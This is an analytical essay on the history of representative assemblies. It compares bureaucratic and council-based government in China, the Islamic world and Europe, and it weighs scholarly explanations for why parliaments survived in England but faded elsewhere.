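The worldwide samples provide little evidence about medieval Europe in particular, and one of Stasavage's own tests suggests that variable land can't explain why Europe differed. He compared harvests from individual places in medieval England with harvests in ancient Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq. Average yields in Sumer were three or four times higher, but after he adjusted for this, the spread of good and bad harvests was so similar that both sets could have come from the same statistical distribution.

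His explanation for Europe therefore relies mainly on its rulers' lack of officials and of the skills that officials needed. The most striking evidence is how little revenue these rulers collected. He compares central government revenue as a share of economic output in Song China in 1086, Abbasid Iraq in 850, and England and France in about 1300. The Song and Abbasid governments took roughly ten times as large a share as the English and French kings. The Chinese share was a tenth of output or more, which would put England and France at around one per cent.

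These figures are rough, since nobody measured national output in 850. They also leave out local taxes and the tithe, which Europeans paid to the church. But a gap of ten to one would remain even if the estimates were quite inaccurate.

Its implications for administration are less clear. Farmers on highly productive land have more left over after feeding themselves, so a ruler can take a larger share before they starve, which could explain some of the gap. A bureaucracy also did not guarantee that taxes would stay high. The low-tax Chinese empire that Sng describes came much later than the Song.

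The size of the French administration is more direct evidence. Philip IV, who called the assembly of 1302, ended up with a permanent central staff of a few dozen people and no permanent army, despite his reputation as a great builder of royal government. Stasavage cites Philip's biographer, Joseph Strayer, who argued that the king had to find alternatives to force because he had so little of it. Mostly he negotiated with one local group after another for their consent and help in raising the money.

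### How China and the caliphs got their officials

According to Stasavage, China's rulers had no such difficulty, even very early on. The Shang kings of the second millennium BCE inherited the throne under strict rules, and he finds no evidence that a council had any say in the succession. They could field tens of thousands of soldiers. Under their successors, the Western Zhou (1047–772 BCE), there is clear evidence of a bureaucracy with separate departments for the secretariat, the armies and the royal household.

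Many Zhou officials inherited their posts, which would have made them hard to control. Over time, promotion by merit became more common. The Tang and Song dynasties then perfected an examination system that let the emperor recruit educated men without going through powerful families. The best way for an ambitious family to join the elite was now to get a son into government. In western Europe, by contrast, kings gave land in return for military service, and the families who held it gradually became independent of the crown. Those families later filled the upper ranks of medieval assemblies.

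China shows that a large state could run for a very long time on officials instead of councils. It is weaker evidence on whether officials destroy councils, because there was no known Chinese council they could have destroyed. It also fits poorly with the correlation that Feinman and colleagues found, since examination officials owed their posts to merit and still served an autocrat.

The Islamic world is a better test because it did start with councils. Before Islam, rulers in Arabia consulted tribal elders. These rulers had no officials or standing army, and nomads who disliked a decision could leave. Muhammad seems to have governed by consultation too. According to tradition, the community chose the first four caliphs. The Koran refers twice to *shura*, or consultation.

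In the seventh century Arab armies conquered Iraq from the Sasanian dynasty of Persia. Its irrigated farmland, the Sawad, was far more productive and densely populated than Arabia, and the Sasanians had recently built a central bureaucracy to tax it. The conquerors removed the Sasanian leadership but kept the tax officials. Within a few decades the caliphate was hereditary, and caliphs could govern with little consultation, although people protested.

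Stasavage uses this sequence to argue against the view that Islam itself was hostile to democracy. The religion stayed the same after the conquest of Iraq, but its rulers acquired a bureaucracy. He adds that the Sasanian reforms were only about a century old, so if the conquest had happened in the sixth century, the conquerors would have had no such bureaucracy to inherit.

But the conquest changed other things at the same time. Stasavage acknowledges that elders who had met face to face could not easily do so across an empire thousands of miles wide, and that nobody had yet worked out a system of representation that might have replaced their meetings. The caliphs also now had a victorious army and the wealth of a conquered country. Any of these could have weakened the councils even without the tax officials, and we can't tell from one case how much each contributed.

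Byzantium, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, is a closer example of officials taking over a council from within. Emperors enlarged its senate and filled it with their own bureaucrats. Leo VI, who reigned from 886 to 912, took away its remaining real powers. By then most members owed their careers to the emperor, so few can have had a reason to object.

### Why the Carolingians fell back on assemblies

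In the west, the Roman Empire left much less bureaucracy behind. Even at its largest, the late Roman bureaucracy had around 30,000 officials, about a quarter as many as Han China had in roughly the same era. Rome relied on city councils to collect taxes in the provinces. Some of this local organisation survived the empire's fall in places such as Gaul, but the central offices that had connected it did not.

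The Carolingian dynasty, which ruled the Frankish kingdom from 752 to 987, tried to build a replacement. Its king Charlemagne governed some ten million people across about 1.5 million square kilometres. This territory had around six hundred counties north of the Alps, each under a count.

In principle the king could replace a count whenever he liked, and the count was supposed to come from elsewhere so that he would have no local friends to protect. But kings rarely replaced them. By 802 some local magnates were already running their home counties, and some counts stayed in one place for as long as thirty years. By the end of the ninth century the office had become hereditary. Mayshar and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a king who can't check on his governors ends up leaving them in place.

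Charlemagne sent out royal inspectors called *missi dominici*, usually in pairs of one layman and one churchman, to check that counts carried out his orders. There were very few of them. In 1890 the historian Victor Krause could find only 108 events involving *missi* in Charlemagne's 46-year reign. Many records must have disappeared, but Stasavage reckons there were probably no more than a few dozen *missi* at work at any time. Historians disagree about how much influence the *missi* had, and some think others have underestimated it.

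With so few officials, the Carolingians never managed to set up regular central taxation. They lived mostly off their own lands, and some of the taxes they did collect were called "gifts". When Charlemagne made the tithe compulsory in 779, the money went mainly to the church.

So once a year or so, leading men from across the kingdom met the king in an assembly, reached a consensus and went home to carry out the decisions. Hincmar, the archbishop of Reims, described the practice in 882, perhaps with some nostalgia. Germanic peoples had held assemblies for centuries, but in Stasavage's view nobody in a settled society had done so over such a large area.

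This supports the idea that a ruler without a bureaucracy turns to assemblies, with two reservations. Those who came were counts and bishops, many of whom the king had helped appoint, so it's debatable whether they formed a council independent of him. A long gap also separates these meetings from the first parliaments of the late twelfth century. The Carolingians' more lasting contribution may have been accidental. By letting counties become family property, they helped create a class of nobles whom later kings could not ignore.

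### Whether it matters which came first

Modern democracies have both councils and officials, which would be very hard to explain if the two were only ever substitutes. Stasavage explains it with a sequencing argument. People who meet regularly in an assembly get used to acting together, so when officials appear later, the assembly may be strong enough to restrain the ruler and share control of the officials. It may even find them useful, since trained officials are better at some tasks. People never get this practice where a bureaucracy comes first.

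He applies this to western Europe as a whole. War eventually forced its rulers to build strong administrations, but by then assemblies were established and had learned to operate across entire kingdoms.

He finds a smaller-scale example in self-governing towns. From about the eleventh century, many towns in Italy, the Low Countries and elsewhere won the right to run their own affairs. Their governments began with fairly broad participation and acquired officials later. Power often passed to a narrower group, but the towns rarely became autocracies unless, as in Florence, a prince took over the surrounding region. China had a commercial boom at around the same time, but its cities never gained this independence because the Song dynasty could send existing officials to tax trade directly.

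The evidence from the towns is inconclusive, because Stasavage also thinks their small size helped by letting citizens watch officials who lived nearby. If that oversight protected the councils, it may not have mattered much whether councils or officials came first.

Evidence from the modern world is just as hard to interpret. In *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, Hariri (2012) found that countries outside Europe that had developed states before colonisation were less likely to become democratic later. The sequencing argument predicts this pattern, but Hariri attributes it to strong local states limiting what European colonisers could do and so keeping out European institutions and ideas. On that account, early officials need not have weakened any local council.

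Ahmed and Stasavage also compared past councils with present-day governments in 73 countries. Countries whose earlier societies had councils score about one point higher today on a seven-point scale of limits on the executive. This could mean that early habits last, although many of those societies no longer exist or have very little influence on the countries that now contain them. Ahmed and Stasavage warn against concluding, for example, that Canada is a democracy because the Huron had councils.

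A lasting legacy of this kind would fit the sequencing argument better than the information theory, which implies none.

Whether Byzantium fits the sequencing argument depends on how its senate is dated. If it is dated from the Roman senate, which was far older than the imperial bureaucracy, the council came first and still lost. But the senate in Constantinople dates only from the fourth century, after the emperor Diocletian had begun to expand the bureaucracy, and by that date the officials came first. Byzantium also makes it harder to speak of a "European" path, since the continent's longest-lasting Roman state took the bureaucratic path.

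The argument also depends heavily on accidents of timing. If a conquest one century earlier could have changed the political future of the Middle East, then the theory explains what happened after the conquest but could not have predicted the conquest itself. Historians can reasonably argue this way, but it makes the claim difficult to test, because there are only a handful of large regions to compare and each had its own accidents.

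France is the most serious difficulty for the sequencing argument. When the Estates General first met in 1302, the king's central staff could have fit in one large room. The assembly clearly came before the bureaucracy, so on a simple version of the argument it should have been able to survive later kings and their officials, but it did not.

Stasavage's account of England suggests that an assembly's chances of survival may have depended on whether its members could make decisions for the whole kingdom, as well as on whether it existed before a bureaucracy. From the fourteenth century, English kings insisted that members of parliament come without binding mandates, and a majority decision then applied to everyone. In much of continental Europe, communities could still tie their deputies to instructions or refuse to accept the assembly's decisions. This protected each community from the king,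 but it may have left the assembly with little power to act.

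## Why assemblies lasted in some European countries and not others

France and England both had assemblies before their kings had many officials, but only the English assembly kept its control over taxation. Historians who compare European states have most often attributed such differences to war.

The German historian Otto Hintze argued in 1906 that the way a country defended itself largely determined how its rulers governed. A prince with long land borders needed a standing army. To supply it he needed regular taxes and officials, and once he had soldiers and officials he could stop asking assemblies for consent. English kings were protected by the sea and relied on a navy and a part-time militia, which were little use for forcing their subjects to pay taxes.

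Hintze wrote in 1931 that war had also helped create assemblies, because rulers who competed with equally strong neighbours had to win over the people who could pay. Møller's *The Birth of Representative Institutions* (2017), a study of the Crown of Aragon, criticises historians for concentrating on war and taxes. In Møller's account, the earliest meetings there dealt mainly with the royal succession and the distribution of land. Other historians point to the assemblies of 1225 and 1228, which raised money for an invasion.

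In *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992), Brian Downing examined how war could destroy assemblies. The "military revolution" was the shift, mostly after 1500, to gunpowder, modern fortresses and large paid armies. By the seventeenth century the largest French armies were almost four times the size of those of the 1470s, and the largest Spanish armies fifteen times. Downing thought that assemblies fell where a ruler had to pay for such an army out of his own country's resources, as in Brandenburg-Prussia and France, and survived where he could avoid this. The sea protected England, the Dutch had trade and allies, and Swedish armies lived off the lands they occupied. Poland, which never built a modern army, kept its assembly but eventually lost its independence.

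These theories only partly conflict with the claim about bureaucracy, since both Hintze and Downing expected war to produce officials as well as soldiers. They differ from it on whether officials or soldiers made consent unnecessary. The most useful cases for deciding between the two explanations are those in which a ruler got rid of an assembly while still having few officials of his or her own.

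### Ertman's four kinds of state

In *Birth of the Leviathan* (1997), the sociologist Thomas Ertman objected that theories of this kind assume absolutism and bureaucracy went together. He classified eighteenth-century states by whether the ruler shared power over laws and taxes with an assembly and, separately, by how officials held their posts. He called an administration "bureaucratic" if the government could dismiss its officials, and "patrimonial" if they held their posts as a kind of property that they had bought, inherited or reserved for their own class.

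| | Officials the government could dismiss | Offices held as property |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler shared power with an assembly | Britain | Poland, Hungary |
| Ruler did not share power | German principalities, Denmark | France, Spain, Portugal, Naples |

Poland, Hungary, Denmark and the German principalities each had either a strong assembly or professional officials, as we would expect if one substituted for the other. Britain does not fit this pattern, because it had both a powerful parliament and a professional tax service. France does not fit either. Its kings taxed without the Estates General, but many of the men who assessed and collected the taxes had bought their posts and could sell them or leave them to their heirs.

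The local elites who ran the French king's taxes were not a bureaucracy by the definition used here. The king still depended on them, but he dealt with them individually, as buyers of offices, instead of together in an assembly. The simple trade-off between officials and assemblies leaves out this possibility.

A defender of the claim could reply that an office-holder who lived on fees from the tax had good reason to collect it, whether or not the king could dismiss him. This is a fair point, but it changes the claim, because a ruler could then escape his assembly without a bureaucracy if he found people who would collect the tax without meeting as a body and setting conditions.

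Ertman's explanation starts with local government. In England, Poland and Hungary, kings governed through counties whose leading inhabitants took part in the courts, local defence and taxation. In France, Germany and much of southern Europe, authority had broken up after the Carolingian empire collapsed. Rulers there reassembled it piece by piece and put their own agents in charge of each district.

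Ertman thought these arrangements shaped the assemblies. Where counties governed themselves, their representatives had already worked together, and nobles and commoners from the same place shared interests. Elsewhere, clergy, nobles and towns usually sat in separate chambers and protected their own privileges. A king could win over one order to the detriment of another, for instance by exempting nobles from a tax that the towns would pay.

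The outcome also depended on when sustained military competition began. Before about 1450, few people had the legal and financial training to run a large tax system. Rulers who needed one early, as the French kings did, had to accept the terms of those who could provide it, which often included owning their offices. Buying the offices back later was very expensive. Rulers who first faced this competition after 1450 could recruit from a growing number of university graduates and learn from other countries' mistakes.

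These two causes explain how France differed from the German principalities, but they don't fit England, Poland or Hungary. England was self-governing and faced military competition early, so it should have had a parliament and offices held as property. Poland and Hungary faced it late, so they should have had assemblies and bureaucracies. In fact, England developed a bureaucracy, while offices in Poland and Hungary were held as property. Ertman therefore added a third cause, the influence of the assemblies themselves. In his account, the English parliament pressed for honest, salaried officials in the seventeenth century because its members wanted to know where the money went, while Polish and Hungarian nobles used their diets to keep royal officials out.

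The explanation is less impressive than it first appears, because it needs a third cause to explain two of its four categories. But that third cause matters a great deal for the claim about bureaucracy. If Polish nobles used their diet to prevent the king from hiring officials, then Poland lacked a bureaucracy because it had a strong assembly. A table showing that assemblies lasted where officials were scarce would not show whether the strong assemblies or the scarcity of officials came first.

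### Distance, towns and the frequency of meetings

Statistical studies can cover more states than Ertman could. Most of them measure how often an assembly met, but none of those described here separately measures how many officials a ruler had.

Stasavage (2010), in *When Distance Mattered*, compared 24 European states between 1250 and 1750. According to Møller (2017), in *State Formation, Regime Change, and Economic Development*, he recorded how often each state's assembly met, on a scale from never to annually, and whether it could audit or direct the ruler's spending. Only eight of the 24 states had an assembly with this power over spending at any point, among them Siena, Florence and England after 1688.

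Stasavage found that geographically compact states were much better at sustaining active assemblies. Travel was slow and expensive, so representatives from distant districts could not attend often, and the people at home struggled to learn what they were doing. This might help explain why the Estates General faded even though French kings began with so few officials. But distance also made it harder for a king to supervise his tax collectors, so a country's size could hinder both assemblies and bureaucracies. Poland does not fit this explanation well, because it was one of the largest states in Europe and its diet kept meeting until the late eighteenth century.

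In *The Rise and Decline of European Parliaments*, van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker (2012) used a similar measure, the number of years in each century in which a parliament met. They followed 32 states from the Leonese meeting of 1188 to the French Revolution. Parliaments spread across Latin Europe until about 1500. They then met less and less often in the south and centre of the continent, but became more active in England and the Netherlands. The timing of the decline fits the growth of royal administration and the growth of armies equally well.

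*Endogenous Parliaments* (Abramson and Boix, 2019) covers more than three hundred political units between 1200 and 1900, both independent states and parts of larger monarchies that had their own institutions, such as Valencia and Sicily. Abramson and Boix also counted city councils, and assemblies that included no townspeople. About 55 per cent of the units held a meeting in any given year from the thirteenth to the fifteenth century, but just over a third did by the end of the eighteenth. In the British Isles and the Low Countries, the rate stayed at around three-quarters or higher from the early fifteenth century onwards.

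One explanation traces the difference to towns. Places with good soil and a suitable climate could feed more people, so towns grew there early. Those towns attracted craftsmen, whose skills produced further growth, and the craftsmen and merchants became strong enough to force limits on their rulers. On this view, an early start in building towns led to both wealth and parliaments; parliaments did not make regions rich, nor did wealth at any particular moment produce parliaments.

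Early towns could also have caused the differences that other scholars attribute to missing officials. Merchants' movable wealth and loans gave them bargaining power under any kind of administration. To test the link between towns and parliaments, Abramson and Boix used temperature changes that affected how much grain an area could grow. Parliaments couldn't affect the temperature, so this method helps rule out the possibility that they caused the towns. It doesn't help in judging whether officials later destroyed the parliaments.

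How often an assembly met is also an imperfect measure of its power. Abramson and Boix acknowledge that they used it because few records describe exactly what each assembly could do. The Catalan Corts seldom met in the seventeenth century, but a standing committee defended its rights and managed its taxes between meetings. The Polish diet met regularly during long periods when it could decide almost nothing. Counting meetings therefore makes the Polish diet look much more powerful than the Corts.

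### What war did to the power to tax

A medieval king who went to war usually had to call an assembly. *Window of Opportunity* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato 2023) examines when this led kings to summon townspeople as well as nobles and clergy. It covers 44 monarchies that existed in 1200 and their part in 848 conflicts. No king summoned townspeople to a tax-granting council until his country had self-governing towns. Among monarchies whose first such town appeared in the twelfth century, half had a parliament by about 1326. Among those whose first appeared in the thirteenth century, half had one by 1397.

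Once those towns existed, war made a parliament more likely. A monarchy that averaged one conflict a year for 25 years was 5.6 percentage points more likely to found a parliament in any given year than one that had not fought. If the peaceful monarchy had no chance of founding one, the warlike monarchy would have a 76 per cent chance of doing so over 25 years.

Cox and colleagues argue that assemblies lasted where rulers lacked officials. Self-governing towns collected taxes that the king couldn't collect himself, and it was easier to bargain with all of them together. They call this a "window of opportunity" that closed when rulers built tax bureaucracies. But they did not measure bureaucracy, and their statistics cover only the time before each parliament began, not how long it lasted. They also left seven monarchies that never founded a parliament out of the main statistical analysis.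 One of these, Byzantium, had officials. Others, such as Bulgaria, might have shown whether a ruler without a bureaucracy could also do without a parliament.

To support their point about the window closing, they cite an early version of another of their own studies, *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato 2025). The published version examines 101 territories in nine western European monarchies. In 1500 each had an assembly that could refuse taxes and a hereditary king who decided how to spend them. This arrangement often led to deadlock, because the assembly could not ensure that the king would spend the money as he had promised.

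As wars became more expensive, either the king could take away the assembly's power to refuse taxes or the assembly could take control of spending. By 1789 kings had taken away that power in more than half of the territories, and assemblies had gained control of spending in about a tenth. The rest, mostly on the edges of the larger monarchies, still had the medieval arrangement, in which the assembly could refuse taxes and the king controlled spending. Cox and colleagues suggest that kings won more often because a king could act alone and choose which territory to confront, whereas his opponents had to organise a common defence.

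War made these confrontations more frequent. In any given year, an attempt to reduce an assembly's power over taxes was 3.6 percentage points more likely in a territory whose ruler had been at war throughout the previous decade than in one whose ruler had been at peace. If the peaceful territory faced no risk, the territory at war would have about a 31 per cent chance of at least one attempt over ten years. The 3.6-point estimate accounts for lasting differences between territories and for events that affected all of Europe at once.

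Two features of the data limit what this result can prove. First, Cox and colleagues included attempts that provoked a major tax revolt, so some of the attempts they counted failed. Second, about four-fifths of the territories belonged to France or Spain. Forty-five French provinces with the same king and the same wars are not really independent cases, although the result holds when the calculation allows for this.

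The study also can't separate the arrival of officials from the loss of consent. One reform it counts is the introduction of royal tax collectors in French provinces that previously had their own estates. There, the arrival of officials and the defeat of the assembly were the same event, so neither can explain the other.

The most important finding for the claim about bureaucracy is that kings still needed the help of towns or provincial estates after they could impose new taxes without their consent, at least in much of the kingdom. In all but one of the absolutist monarchies in the sample, the king left these bodies to collect and spend a large part of the revenue. They also advanced him money in wartime and recovered it from the taxes.

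Kenkel and Paine's *A Theory of External Wars and European Parliaments* (2023) offers a formal model to explain why war both filled assemblies and destroyed them. In the model, a king asks his elites for money to defend the country but may keep it for himself. Accepting a parliament makes that harder.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, landowners have estates worth 60, the king has 40, and he asks them for 10 to spend on defence.

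- Under a mild threat, the country has an 83 per cent chance of surviving without the extra defences and a 91 per cent chance with them. Landowners can expect to keep 50 if they refuse and about 45 if they pay, so they refuse even a king they trust.
- Under a moderate threat, the chances are 63 and 77 per cent. Paying is now slightly better for the landowners than refusing (38.5 against 37.5), but only if the money really goes on defence. A king with no constraints would do a little better by keeping it. The landowners therefore pay only if a parliament can hold him to his promise, and he accepts one because he would be worse off without the tax.
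- Under a severe threat, the chances are 50 and 67 per cent. The king's own property is in so much danger that he would spend the money on defence anyway. Landowners know this and pay without demanding a parliament.

Merchants could react differently to a severe threat because they could leave. If moving abroad would save 30 of their 60, they would leave rather than pay when the country had less than a 60 per cent chance of surviving even if well defended. For both groups, a parliament is most likely when the danger is serious but not overwhelming.

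Kenkel and Paine support the model with historical examples and with figures on ten large states, but they do not measure bureaucracy. In their extended version, a king who can't get agreement uses an army to force people to pay. This version is closer to Hintze's view than to Stasavage's, and it suggests that a ruler with enough soldiers might tax without consent before he had many tax officials.

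### Castile, Catalonia, Holland, Poland and Denmark

The statistical studies have no separate measure of officials, so the best available test is to examine who administered taxes in individual countries when their assemblies gained or lost power.

| | Who assessed and collected taxes | The ruler's own officials | What became of the assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castile | Mostly the towns, often through contractors | A treasury, and royal governors in the main towns | Lost its independence in 1632 and did not meet after 1664 |
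| Catalonia | A standing committee of the Corts | A viceroy with a small staff | Philip V abolished it after conquering Barcelona in 1714 |
| Holland | The towns and the provincial States | A small Habsburg administration, until the revolt | Became the governing body of the province |
| Poland | Nobles and their nominees | Few outside the royal estates | Met until the 1790s, but one member could block it |
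| Denmark | Mostly nobles who governed districts for the crown | Toll collectors, then salaried district officials after 1660 | Did not meet again after 1660 |

Holland best fits the claim that assemblies survived where rulers lacked bureaucracies. In 1542 the emperor Charles V, who ruled the Netherlands, needed money for war and authorised the provincial assemblies to collect new excise taxes. As Cox and colleagues explain, the assemblies then sold annuities, which paid investors a regular income out of those taxes, and gave Charles most of the money from the sales.

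Investors accepted this because the ruler's own officials never handled the money. If they had collected the taxes, Charles could have spent the revenue on something other than his debts. A court could also enforce a contract against a town or province far more easily than against an emperor. A larger bureaucracy therefore could not have replaced the assembly, and might have made it harder for Charles to borrow. When the northern provinces declared independence in 1581, the States of Holland already had experience of raising taxes and managing debt, and took control of spending as well.

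Local control of taxes was not enough to preserve the Cortes, Castile's representative assembly. Castilian towns collected much of the crown's revenue, and in the early seventeenth century the Cortes and the town councils administered the *millones*, a tax that fell mainly on food and drink. They attached conditions to the grant and tried to control how the king spent it. *War, Trade, and the Roots of Representative Governance* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2021) dates the end of the Cortes as an effective parliament to 1632, when the crown made the towns send deputies with full powers to agree to taxes. After 1664 the crown stopped calling the Cortes and asked the towns individually to renew the *millones*.

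This is strong evidence against the simple form of the claim. The Castilian king still needed urban elites to run his taxes and still asked for their consent, but he could get it without an assembly. Ertman's point about divided estates helps explain why. Nobles and clergy had stopped attending in 1538, and few people outside the towns with a seat had much reason to defend the Cortes. The king also had silver from American mines, which he could use without Castilians' consent.

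In Castile, giving deputies full powers removed the towns' main protection against a king who could put pressure on a few dozen deputies. In England, full powers seem to have strengthened parliament by helping it act for the whole kingdom. Whether binding mandates strengthened or weakened an assembly may have depended on how strong it was otherwise.

In Denmark and Catalonia, rulers defeated the assemblies before bringing in officials. Frederick III called the Danish estates to Copenhagen in 1660, just after a disastrous war with Sweden. The clergy and townspeople resented the nobles' exemption from taxes and joined the king against them. He became a hereditary and absolute monarch, and the Royal Law of 1665 set out his new powers. Salaried officials replaced the noble district governors only after the events of 1660. The king did have one important source of money that required no grant,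 the toll on ships passing through the Sound into the Baltic.

The Catalan Corts had an even better claim to control taxation than the Castilian Cortes, because its standing committee had its own collectors. It lost this position by supporting the losing side in the War of the Spanish Succession. After Philip V's army took Barcelona in 1714, his government abolished Catalonia's institutions and had officials survey property for a new tax. Abramson and Boix report that conquerors often shut down assemblies elsewhere too, although war led assemblies to meet slightly more often in the short run.

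Both cases fit Hintze and Downing better than they fit the argument about officials. The new officials may still have prevented the assemblies from coming back, but Sweden's estates did come back. The Swedish crown became absolute in 1680 and had a capable administration, but after Charles XII died without an heir in 1718, the estates recovered their powers and kept them until a royal coup in 1772. A succession dispute and exhaustion after a long war were enough to restore the assembly, even though the king's officials were still in place.

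Poland's kings came closest to having no alternative to elite consent. They were elected, had few officials and could not tax the nobles without the diet. The diet outlived most of its counterparts, as the claim predicts. But the nobles had never accepted that a majority could bind everyone, and in 1652 a single deputy's objection broke up a session. Later deputies did the same so often that for much of the next century the diet could seldom agree on taxes or an army. Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria, which all had far larger armies, divided the country among themselves.

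## England, where a strong crown and a strong parliament grew together

English kings, like Poland's, had few paid officials, but they could make their nobles attend, serve and pay. Boucoyannis (2021) argues in *Kings as Judges* that this power over the nobility made the English parliament last. If she is right, assemblies survived because rulers were strong enough to compel their nobles, not because they were administratively weak.

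Boucoyannis thinks that theories in which kings trade rights for taxes have a central problem. As she writes on Broadstreet, they need elites who are both weak enough for a king to build a state over them and strong enough to restrain him. In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015), she proposes instead that nobles organised against a king only when he was already taking a lot from them. Where he couldn't tax them, they had no reason to defend an assembly, and the towns were too weak to defend it alone.

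### What English kings could demand

Everyone who held land in England held it ultimately from the king, who could take it back from a tenant who failed in his duties. Boucoyannis used the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* to study 317 nobles from 1200 to 1350, and the crown had confiscated land from at least 44 per cent of them. She also compared English and French royal revenue from 1130 to 1700, and found that English kings were already raising two to three times as much as French kings before parliament took shape. Before 1400 they could also raise three times as many soldiers per head of population.

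The confiscation figure may be too high for nobles in general, because biographical dictionaries favour people who did something memorable, such as rebelling against the king. But even half that figure would mean an English noble ran a real risk of losing his land.

English kings probably taxed more heavily than French ones, though it is unclear by how much. Boucoyannis cites Joseph Strayer's judgement that in the 1290s the English could match the French "pound for pound" with much less than a quarter of France's wealth. That would mean the English king took more than four times as large a share of his subjects' wealth. But Stasavage estimates that in about 1300 Edward I's share of national output was only slightly larger than Philip IV's. England and France were at war for part of the 1290s, which may explain some of the difference between these estimates, and figures for medieval output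 are rough.

A king could demand attendance at parliament. From the eleventh century, a noble who stayed away from the king's court marked himself as a rebel, and later a noble who missed a parliament without royal permission risked a penalty. Counties and towns had to pay their representatives' expenses, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. At first few members served more than once. People eventually wanted seats so much that parliament passed laws to stop outsiders from taking them, but this was in the early fifteenth century, when parliament was already about two hundred years old.

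### Parliament as a court

According to Boucoyannis, at most a third of English and French meetings before 1350 dealt with taxation. The share was 15 per cent in the two decades before the "Model Parliament" of 1295, which included nobles, clergy, knights and townsmen. In her view, wars came too irregularly for taxation alone to turn occasional meetings into an institution.

Justice could do so because people always had lawsuits and grievances. *A Theory of Institutional Emergence* (2021), a chapter of Boucoyannis's book, describes parliament as the main place to submit petitions to the king. It was also England's highest court, a role the House of Lords kept until 2009. In France, the body that met about as regularly was the *Parlement* of Paris, a law court with no power to grant taxes. Because English nobles came to parliament regularly for judicial business, the king could ask them for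 money there and they could combine against him.

This helps explain why kings kept calling parliaments after fixing the quotas of 1334, a question the information theory leaves open. A king who needed a court had another reason to call a parliament.

It also suggests why so few people defended the Castilian Cortes in the seventeenth century. Justice was the Cortes's main business too, but most nobles and clergy were outside the reach of the king's courts. They therefore had less reason to attend, and the Cortes became an assembly of towns.

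Counting meetings shows how often parliament dealt with taxes, but not how much those meetings mattered. A king about to lose a war might concede more at one meeting than in ten years of hearing petitions. Boucoyannis's own figures for the commons are also consistent with taxation having played a part.

| Years | Parliaments | With the commons present | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1258–1286 | 50 | 6 | 12% |
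| 1290–1310 | 34 | 13 | 38% |
| 1311–1327 | 19 | 17 | 89% |

The commons became regular members while Edward I and his son were fighting expensive wars in France and Scotland. Boucoyannis treats the attendance of nobles and commons as separate developments, and the table suggests they may have had different causes. Parliament may have arisen to provide justice, and the king may have widened it to include the commons because he needed taxes.

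### What kings gave in return for taxes

Magna Carta, the charter that rebellious barons forced on King John in 1215, is the best-known case of English subjects limiting a king who needed money. Boucoyannis points out that only two of its 63 articles concerned taxation, and that later versions left both out. Most of the rest dealt with courts, property and administration. Over the next two centuries parliament asked kings to confirm the charter forty times, usually when the king wanted a tax. She takes this as a sign that subjects got little in return for their taxes, since kings kept breaking the promise.

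Boucoyannis sees other concessions similarly. In 1297 Edward I agreed to give up the *maltolt*, an unpopular tax on wool, but he brought it back in 1303 and the dispute lasted another forty years. In 1290 he expelled England's Jews at parliament's request and received £110,000, the largest tax of his reign. Historians often describe this as a bargain, but she argues that the king gave up almost nothing, because royal taxation had already impoverished the Jewish community.

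Boucoyannis's account fits Henry III less well. After 1237 he asked the barons for ten grants, and they refused every one. She answers that he had already taken large sums from them and others by different means, such as court fines and requisitions of food. This explains why the barons were angry, but not how they were able to refuse. Even an English king evidently couldn't collect some taxes without agreement.

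John's reign offers similar evidence. Stasavage calculates that John usually took about one per cent of national output, then roughly tripled that share in the years just before 1215. The barons rebelled, and his revenue collapsed. Even at its peak, John's share was less than half of what the Abbasid caliphs had taken from Iraq and less than a third of what the Song emperors took in China. Those governments sustained their rates without this kind of revolt, which Stasavage attributes to their bureaucracies. No English king sustained John's highest rate until late in the reign of Henry VIII, more than three hundred years later.

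So John was stronger than a French king but weaker than a Chinese emperor. Stasavage's comparison fits his explanation for Europe as a whole, but it doesn't explain why England, with its unusually powerful crown, kept its parliament when other European countries lacked officials too. Boucoyannis is more convincing on that narrower question.

### Why full powers helped parliament

Mandates gave a community more protection than full powers did, but Boucoyannis thinks that parliaments lasted where kings managed to impose full powers.

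The idea of full powers came from Roman law, in which a person could authorise an agent to act for him in court and had to accept the result. The medieval church adopted the practice so that clergy could send someone else to distant councils, and kings then borrowed it. Edward I's summons of 1295 required representatives to have full powers so that business "shall not remain unfinished in any way for defect of this power". Stasavage finds similar wording in every summons to parliament from 1294 until 1872. The commons last insisted on consulting the people at home in 1339–40, when Edward III wanted an exceptionally large sum for his war with France.

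Making such a rule work everywhere took a lot of organisation. Between 1313 and 1316 alone, the sheriffs, the king's chief officers in each county, administered about 640 elections in county courts and towns on his orders. French kings also asked for deputies with full powers, but the deputies often replied that they had no authority to agree and would have to ask at home.

French assemblies could be much bolder than English ones. They claimed the right to judge whether a war was necessary, insisted that taxes stop when it ended, and sometimes got their money back if the enemy never came. In 1355 the Estates agreed to pay for the defence of the kingdom only if they could meet regularly, take part in government and control how the money was collected and spent. They also wanted nobles to pay more than rich commoners, but the nobles didn't comply and the agreement failed.

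The failure in 1355 supports Boucoyannis's view that demanding rights was not enough. The Estates had asked for more control over taxation than English parliaments had at the time, but neither they nor the king could make the nobles honor the agreement. French kings went on negotiating separately with provinces and towns, and the central assembly became easy to do without.

Although full powers had not saved the Castilian Cortes, they probably helped the English parliament survive because the men who held them represented every county and faced the king alongside the nobles.

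### The Anglo-Saxon exception

Stasavage agrees that England was different, and he dates the difference to before the Norman Conquest of 1066. Roman government had collapsed more completely in Britain than in Gaul, so Anglo-Saxon kings started with less but could organise what they built more uniformly. They divided the country into shires, or counties, and each shire into districts called hundreds. Edward the Elder, who reigned from 899 to 924, ordered his local officers to hold a meeting every four weeks, where people brought their disputes.

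By about the year 1000, England was the only Christian kingdom in western Europe that had managed to levy a direct tax on farm production. Its kings first levied the tax to pay off Danish raiders, and a yearly tax for the army followed. Stasavage calls the system a "halfway house" between government by officials and government by assembly. The king's own men helped assess the tax, but there were too few of them to do it alone, so he also relied on meetings of local notables.

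The king's great council, the *witan*, was a similar mixture. Witness lists from royal charters under Æthelstan (924–939) sometimes run to a hundred names or more, and many of the same people appear from one meeting to the next. If the king had simply invited his favourites, the names should have changed more often, so social position evidently also affected who attended.

William the Conqueror inherited this machinery. His Domesday survey of 1086, which recorded the country's landed wealth in unusual detail, drew on tax lists from before the Conquest. He kept the royal councils too, but now those who held land from him had a duty to attend.

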